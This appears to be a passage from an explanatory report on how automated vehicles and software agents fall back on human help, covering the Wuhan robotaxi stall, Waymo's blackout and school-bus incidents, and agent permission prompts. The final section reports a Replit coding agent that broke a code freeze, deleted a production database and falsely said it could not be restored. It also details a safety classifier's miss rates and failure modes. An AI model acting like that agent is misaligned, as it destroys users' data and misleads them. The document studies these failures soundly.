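HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes the police notice, which gives few details. Members of the public began reporting at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. The police provisionally attributed this to a system failure and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

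The notice, as HK01 describes it, does not give the number of cars that stopped. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Press estimates range from 80 to about 200.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers' cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and they were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides. A passenger in another car told the press that the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee, and eventually opened the door and left.

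A passenger named Lu told the Chinese press that his emergency button was useless and that his calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours, his car drove itself to the hard shoulder. He was still too afraid to get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. If his account is accurate, the car could steer again by then and had somewhere better to stop.

Several reports also describe rear-end collisions, so the stopped cars did more than delay traffic. This is compatible with the police statement that nobody was hurt.

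Each stop was more dangerous because so many cars stopped at once. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews and each needs 30 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stranded car would be cleared in half an hour, but the last of 100 would take two and a half hours. Customer service lines can also fill up. Engineers who estimate the risk of a stop from single breakdowns will therefore underestimate it if one fault can affect the whole fleet.

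### Unconfirmed explanations

HK01 cites an industry insider who thought the cars had probably stopped after a safety self-check, which would make the stop a deliberate fallback. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without giving a source that the cars stopped in place because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Customer service staff had also told passengers there was a network problem.

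Another explanation is that Baidu's engineers told the cars to stop so that they could collect data. Carscoops (2026) attributes this to one unnamed source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents it as the preliminary result of the investigation, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and says a final report was due by the end of May.

The fault depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars lost their connection, the fallback was badly designed, because it stopped cars that might still have been able to drive. If engineers sent the command, the stop was not a fallback, and Baidu needed stricter control over who could send such commands. In either case, the cars needed to check that a place was suitable before stopping there.

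Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. On 5 September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed. No official finding appears to be public.

### The regulators' response

China's industry ministry responded publicly on 14 April, after meeting officials from the public security and transport ministries. It told local governments to check their own oversight of road tests and fix any problems, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026).

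The evidence for a wider suspension is weaker. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences, preventing companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. In *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the claim. Some cities later began issuing permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, which also relies on unnamed sources.

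A draft national standard addresses the fallback more directly. According to the July column, drafters completed a version for approval on 16 June. The standard would let cars use remote assistance but require the automated driving system to carry out a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or that assistance fails.

*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, September 2026) reports that Apollo Go resumed service in three Wuhan districts at the beginning of August, mainly on simpler suburban roads and avoiding the busiest areas. Restricting the operational design domain this way should make a stop less dangerous, even if the cars' fallback has not changed.

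### Choosing a stopping place

A car can choose a good stopping place only if it still has enough control to get there. Cruise built this into a scale of degraded states, which Exponent reproduces from the company's 2022 safety report:

| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full driving ability, with a harmless fault | Continue for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Full driving ability, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
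| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Main driving functions partly lost | Slow down gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Main driving functions completely lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

On this scale, a car may stop in a worse place as it loses the ability to reach a better one. This is sensible for equipment faults, but it assumes that the car can detect what has failed. Before the San Francisco crash, the car was not in a degraded state. The wheel sensors eventually triggered one. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car slowed gradually, as in state 4. Slowing gradually would help a car leave a junction safely, but in this crash it prolonged the dragging.

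The car must also perceive the space it is about to enter and the space it already occupies. Cameras and lidar designed for the road ahead may not cover the ground beneath the bumper. After a collision, the car could treat any hidden area around it as occupied until a remote employee or someone at the scene confirms that it is clear. Some cars would then block a lane unnecessarily after hitting a traffic cone, but this is usually much less harmful than driving over a person.

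A car also needs a map of hard shoulders, exits and places where it must not stop, such as in a tunnel, on a level crossing or outside a fire station. The map has to be stored on board, because the car may be stopping because it lost its connection. The car should also check the map against what its sensors detect, since a mistake about a lane's edge can make it move unnecessarily when it could have stopped safely.

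A car could prepare for this before anything fails, as the taxiing controller did by always keeping a safe stop within reach. On an elevated road without a hard shoulder, the nearest suitable place to stop may be beyond the next exit. At 60 km/h, a car reaches an exit a kilometre away in one minute. If it has lost its connection but can still perceive the road, driving for that minute is likely to be much safer than a long wait in the middle lane. A car that has also lost its perception may have to stop where it is, and the danger then depends on how soon someone can move it.

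## Waymo in San Francisco and Austin: waiting for a remote operator's answer

A driverless car that is unsure how to continue can also ask a remote operator and wait for an answer, as Waymo's cars do. This fallback failed during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when so many cars asked for advice that the answers came late. It failed again in Austin in January 2026, when an operator gave a car a wrong answer and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

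### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless car but does not drive it. Waymo's agents wait in a pool rather than watching the cars continuously, and software assigns each request to an agent trained for that kind of question. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

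Waymo gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. His office published the letter together with the reply from the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Requests to remote operators range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's own software does all the driving, and it can delay or reject a suggested path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

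A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. It can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo says the median one-way message delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The agent also has to look at the scene and reply, and Waymo's letter gives the average total time as "a matter of seconds". In most cases, the car resolves its question before the agent answers.

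Waymo says a car that loses its connection can drive on to a suitable place and pull over. During the San Francisco blackout, though, cars with a working connection had to wait for an agent to become free.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They went through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

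In some cases, however, a car asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. The car then stayed where it was until an agent dealt with the request, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new and its fleet was smaller.

The city's account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. The two filings give this sequence:

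| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| About 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers take longer. |
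| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route to a fire. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, which the city calculates as up to 64 cases, someone had to collect the car. A summary of a later hearing by the county transport authority, SFCTA, gives at least 63. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled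 robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo cautions that not all these stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in congestion, behind another stationary vehicle or because of other drivers' erratic behaviour. The total is therefore an upper limit on the long waits at dark signals, and the true number may be much lower. The 96% figure does not indicate how long the stops lasted, since a car that waited 50 minutes and then drove on would count the same as one that waited two. Waymo has not published the durations, and the city has no access to the detailed reports the company sends to the commission.

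The city's own records are also incomplete, because its staff were busy with the emergency and recorded problems with driverless cars only when they had time. They still identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency workers moved cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two.

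Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA reports that dispatchers had also struggled to get help earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

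The backlog of requests does not explain every problem, since firefighters found the car near the substation more than two hours before the requests surged. The city also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of stopped cars from those of the blackout. But stopped cars obstructed the ambulance and the second fire engine just as answers were slowing down, and the crowded telephone line made it harder to get those cars moved.

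### How a queue forms

A simple calculation shows how quickly a backlog can develop. Apart from the number of cars, its inputs are assumptions, because Waymo has not published its request rates or said how many agents were working that evening. If 70 agents, the figure for February 2026, are all free to help San Francisco and spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars are on the road at once and each meets one dark signal a minute, the agents fall behind when more than 140 cars, or about 17%, ask for help each minute.

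The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car meets no new signals. If cars ask at a share q of the dark signals they meet, the queue levels off when the cars that are still moving send 140 requests a minute:

**moving cars = 140/q**

If q is 25%, 560 cars are moving and 269 are waiting. The agents answer 140 cars a minute, so each car waits an average of 269/140 = 1.9 minutes.

| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Cars waiting | Average wait for an answer |
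|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 30 seconds |
| 25% | 269 | 1.9 minutes |
| 50% | 549 | 3.9 minutes |

At 10%, the agents keep up, and each car waits only as long as an agent takes to answer. At 25%, the average wait is close to the two-minute threshold for a reportable stop. If half the agents were busy with other cities, 549 cars would each wait almost eight minutes at that same 25%.

Waits could be longer in practice because cars also block one another. Suppose four Waymo cars are in line at a junction, each asks for help only when it reaches the front, and each answer takes two minutes. The fourth car then waits eight minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that agents may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer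 delays than a shortage of agents alone.

### Why ordinary demand is a poor guide

A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days may think it has plenty of agents. Suppose each of the 829 cars normally has a 5% chance of asking for help in any given minute, independently of the other cars. The agents then receive about 41 requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a minute with 140 requests would practically never occur.

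This calculation works only while the requests are independent. When one car meets a delivery van blocking its lane, the other 828 are no more likely to need help. A blackout raises the chance for all of them at once. If that chance goes from 5% to 25%, the agents face about 207 requests a minute. The outage in Wuhan also affected many cars at once.

A larger fleet makes this mistake easier to make. As the fleet grows, the number of independent requests varies less relative to its average, so a company that plans only for them can manage with fewer agents per car. Waymo's letter describes forecasts based on the city, the time of day and the expected number of trips and miles. Waymo also expects its cars to need help less often per mile as the software improves, and its staffing to change accordingly. If Waymo reduces the number of agents per car for this reason, it will have less spare capacity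 for the next event that affects the whole fleet.

A confirmation request also does more harm as the queue grows, because the wait is part of k in the decision rule from the first section. A five-minute wait is 30 times as long as a ten-second one, but it may do far more than 30 times the harm if the car is blocking an ambulance. A level of doubt that justifies asking on a quiet afternoon may therefore not justify it during a blackout. Waymo's cars needed a threshold for asking that took account of the queue.

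Smith argues that if a car waiting for an answer pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be a more accurate classification than Level 4, because the car is relying on a person to complete its fallback. He has proposed that the SAE standard set a minimum level of safety for a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin case, a single car sent one question to a remote operator. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case based on video evidence.

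At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, three of them before the car sent its question, and nobody crashed.

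The car was in a safe state when it asked for help, and it left that state because of the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake, but the wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking separately whether the lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out would at least make the agent look for each signal.

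Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, but for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes a software feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software could misclassify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, but the software fix could not prevent a remote agent's mistake two months later.

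The school district had asked Waymo in November to stop operating while school buses were running, but according to the district, Waymo refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's claim that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. People often break this rule, as the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street show. But testing the claim would require knowing how often each group passes a bus per encounter, and Waymo's statement does not give those rates.

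The investigations are still open. CBS News reported in January that the NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so it may not publish findings until early 2027. In November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the November 2025 correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

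NHTSA will try to find out what caused the later incidents. It has not published the total number or said how many involved an agent's advice. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

### Advice that a car cannot check

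In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim.

The claim is more convincing for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

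The software can still combine the answer with whatever evidence it has. Suppose that the car puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

**(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%**

This probability is much too high for the car to drive past a bus that children are boarding. If the car's initial estimate had been 50%, the same answer would have lowered it to 2%. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a car should treat a "No" that contradicts strong evidence as a reason to ask again.

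Markey also found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars receive help. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas. They make up about half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not a US one. The companies' average one-way connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

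The two incidents give little reason to think that overseas staff or slow connections are the main problem. In Austin, the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the error, because the car had stopped for the bus before it asked and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. In San Francisco, the wait for an agent was far longer than the time a message takes to reach the Philippines.

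Waymo has refused to disclose how often its cars request help, so outsiders cannot calculate how many agents a fleet needs in an emergency. At a March 2026 hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not tell the city's supervisors the ratio of agents to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Its figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles give a worldwide ratio, but not the number of agents available to one city.

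### Reducing the number of questions

Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout. The blackout probably explains any dark signal there, so cars need to ask a remote operator less often. In the queue example, if marking the region reduced the share of signals at which cars ask from 25% to 10%, the number of waiting cars would fall from 269 to 39.

The flag works only if somebody identifies the outage quickly and draws its boundary correctly. Some signals inside the boundary may still work, so the car must still check each one. The flag also helps only with signals that are out. After an earthquake, cars could face cracked roads, fallen wires and police officers directing traffic by hand, and they might need advice about all of these at once.

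Waymo has also introduced an alert for staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge. An alert five minutes after the surge might have let Waymo suspend service about 50 minutes earlier, before the dispatcher called about the blocked fire engine.

But suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because the cars still had to park or return to their depots through the same dark junctions. The city received most of its reports in the two hours after the suspension. The first signals had failed at noon, five hours before the surge, so Waymo could have reduced the number of cars in the area while its agents were still keeping up. The robotaxi company Zoox says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff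 or transfers work to another centre.

### Extra staff and time limits

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the same report, published by the Cyprus Mail, she and Koopman call for additional permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

Solving this by hiring alone would be expensive. If all 829 cars requested help every minute and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would need about 415 agents for one city, nearly six times as many as it had on duty worldwide. Most would be idle on an ordinary day. A company could instead train other employees to help in emergencies, but they would need regular practice, like the pilots and plant operators in earlier sections.

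The telephone line for emergency services needs its own reserve capacity, because a dispatcher whose ambulance is blocked should not have to wait behind routine calls. Waymo told the city in March that it had given the line's staff more training and added a way to prioritise urgent problems.

A time limit would make the cars less dependent on the number of agents. If no answer arrived within, say, 30 seconds, the car would take a default action. Interiano describes a similar principle for Aurora's trucks. If a remote specialist does not respond for any reason, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

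The right default for an unanswered question depends on the question, so no single default fits every case. At a dark traffic signal, a car could proceed as at a four-way stop if it can see the junction clearly, and otherwise turn onto another street or pull over. Beside a school bus, the car should stay where it is, since moving is the dangerous choice and the bus will usually leave soon.

A time limit also works only if the car can still take the default action when the time runs out. A car that requests help after stopping at the front of a queue may have nowhere to pull over. It should send the request earlier, while it can still reach a side street or parking space.

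### Checking answers that permit movement

Asking a second agent would make the mistake in Austin less likely. The car could act on one agent's answer if it said to stay, but ask a second agent before moving past a possible school bus. In the earlier example, a second "No" from an agent who made mistakes independently of the first would reduce the probability that the bus's signals were active from 16% to about 0.4%.

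Two agents may make the same mistake, however, if they see the same unclear image or read the same ambiguous question. If the second agent repeated half of the first agent's errors, the probability would fall only to about 8%. The second agent should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, and preferably look at a different camera view or a later image. The car's cameras can provide another check. If they still detect a flashing light or an extended arm, the car should stay where it is until the agents resolve the contradiction.

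Second checks also take up agents' time. If every request in the queue example needed two answers, the agents could handle only 70 a minute, and the queue would start to grow when about 8% of the cars asked for help. Waymo would have to reserve second checks for questions where a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone. People who approve many requests may also start to do so out of habit, a related problem covered in the section on software agents.

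### New rules in Texas and California

Texas now requires companies to hold a state authorisation before they operate driverless vehicles commercially. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Companies must state that their vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. They must also give the state a plan that tells emergency services how to deal with the vehicles.

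These conditions do not clearly cover either of Waymo's failures. A car waiting for an answer has a working driving system, so a regulator might not treat the wait as a failure that requires a minimal risk condition. The department can restrict or withdraw an authorisation when a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, but says it is unlikely to act in less serious cases. The car that passed the Austin school bus hurt nobody, so the department would have to decide whether such behaviour was likely to cause serious injury.

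The city of Austin had asked TxDMV to go further and require companies to train local emergency workers before starting a service, share their emergency plans with the city and provide a contact who could be reached at any hour. The department rejected these requests in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) because it had no legal authority to impose such requirements.

Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed in 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will face penalties if their vehicles block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. They will also have to provide local technicians who can help at the scene, report how quickly they respond to incidents, and tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure.

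The 30-minute limit is long for an emergency. The 40-minute delay to the San Francisco ambulance might have led to a penalty, but a 20-minute delay to a fire engine would not. Engadget also reports that remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a US licence. Waymo says that its agents are not drivers, so how the rule affects its staff in the Philippines will depend on how the law defines the role.

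San Francisco wants the Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans suited to each fleet's size, joint exercises with the city, and access to data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making, because the company had already identified improvements. The city's proposal would let outsiders test those improvements before the next large emergency.

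### Federal warnings

In July 2026 NHTSA warned companies that operate driverless vehicles that it had found a "clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, and asked the companies to find a solution. The problems had continued since the blackout. Engadget reports that a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and that other Waymo cars ran out of power in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic and had to be towed.

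Later that month, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that these standards should require companies to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops, and define what remote staff may authorise. One test could send a group of cars to a dark junction while nobody answers their requests.

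## Software agents: asking the user before acting

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. The model proposes each action as a tool call, a structured instruction to another program. The surrounding software can ask the user to approve the call before running it. Unlike Waymo's remote staff, whose whole job is answering questions, a software agent's user is usually busy with something else and may face dozens of confirmation requests a day.

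### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The agent kept changing code, and on the ninth day it deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

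An instruction like Lemkin's is part of the text the model uses to generate its next action. The model will usually follow it, but nothing stops the action if it doesn't. An enforced permission works outside the model. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, the database rejects any deletion the agent attempts. Replit had no such barrier, because development and live use shared one database and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr says that Replit users had no way to enforce a freeze.

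The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. But he later found that the rollback worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent's account of its own failure is also generated text and can be wrong, so a person deciding what to do next needs another source of information.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit's documentation now describes the two databases as separate environments. Separating them protects live data even when the model does not follow an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

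Permissions can't express everything a user wants, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than asked.

### Three triggers for a request

The simplest way to decide when an agent should ask the user is a fixed list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running any command or changing any file, with some exceptions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a built-in list of tools, such as file search, that cannot change anything and run without asking. Users can add their own rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines approval modes and fixed policies with a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach on the computer, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*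 (2026).

A list of which actions need approval is predictable, but it is based on an action's form, not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. Uploading code can be ordinary work or a serious leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public.

A separate classifier can take the context into account. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions on the built-in list go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect those edits afterwards through version control. The classifier, which is another language model, checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer,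 leaning towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about any action the first one flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would cut false alarms from 850 to 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases at Anthropic, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

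When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which keeps k in the decision rule small.

The third trigger is uncertainty that the model itself detects. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Such questions can resolve ambiguities that no list covers, but this trigger fails when the model is confident but wrong. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it.

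Developers can combine all three. A list works well for actions that are always harmless or always too dangerous, a classifier for actions whose danger depends on context, and the model's own questions for unclear requests.

### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

A model's confidence is a poor trigger by itself, because a language model can be confident about a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turn it into a rule with a known error rate. Their system, KnowNo, plans actions for robots. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter:

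1. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a share of its confidence.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose share reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Engineers set the threshold by conformal calibration, the method also used for the taxiing aircraft's alarm threshold. They calibrate on example tasks with known answers, so that the correct option falls below the threshold in no more than a chosen share of new tasks.

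Suppose the threshold is 0.20. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above it, and the robot goes ahead. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter setting so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the error limit covers the whole task instead of each step separately.

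"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's raw confidence in each option, starting with the most likely, until the total reaches a threshold. In tests with real robots, the researchers adjusted this threshold so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Another handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%.

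| | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, raw confidence | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, raw confidence | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than a method based on the model's raw confidence, for the same share of correct plans. While sorting food, it asked at 58% of the individual steps, compared with 72% for raw confidence. In a simulation with 200 trials per method and setting, it came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less help.

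KnowNo asked for help in nearly every sorting task, although Ren and colleagues had accepted failure in one task out of four. They had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a household robot would ask. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in carrying out a plan. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of the tasks, but the robot completed only 76%.

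The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a less accurate model leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 tended to pick certain answer letters regardless of what they stood for, yet KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks by asking for help in 86% of them.

The method requires people to answer correctly, which Ren and colleagues name as a limitation. If people chose wrongly in 10% of the kitchen tasks where the robot asked, the success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. The calibration examples must also resemble the tasks the system meets in use, which is easier to arrange for a robot with a few bowls and bins than for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

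### Whether users read the requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests; an earlier figure was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic also describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

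| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

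Anthropic published these results about its own product to explain a change to it. The testers had no live data to lose, and a developer working on a customer's database would probably pay more attention than they did. The experiment, as Anthropic describes it, does not compare how often people and the classifier blocked harmless commands.

In the study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the request did not make the effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

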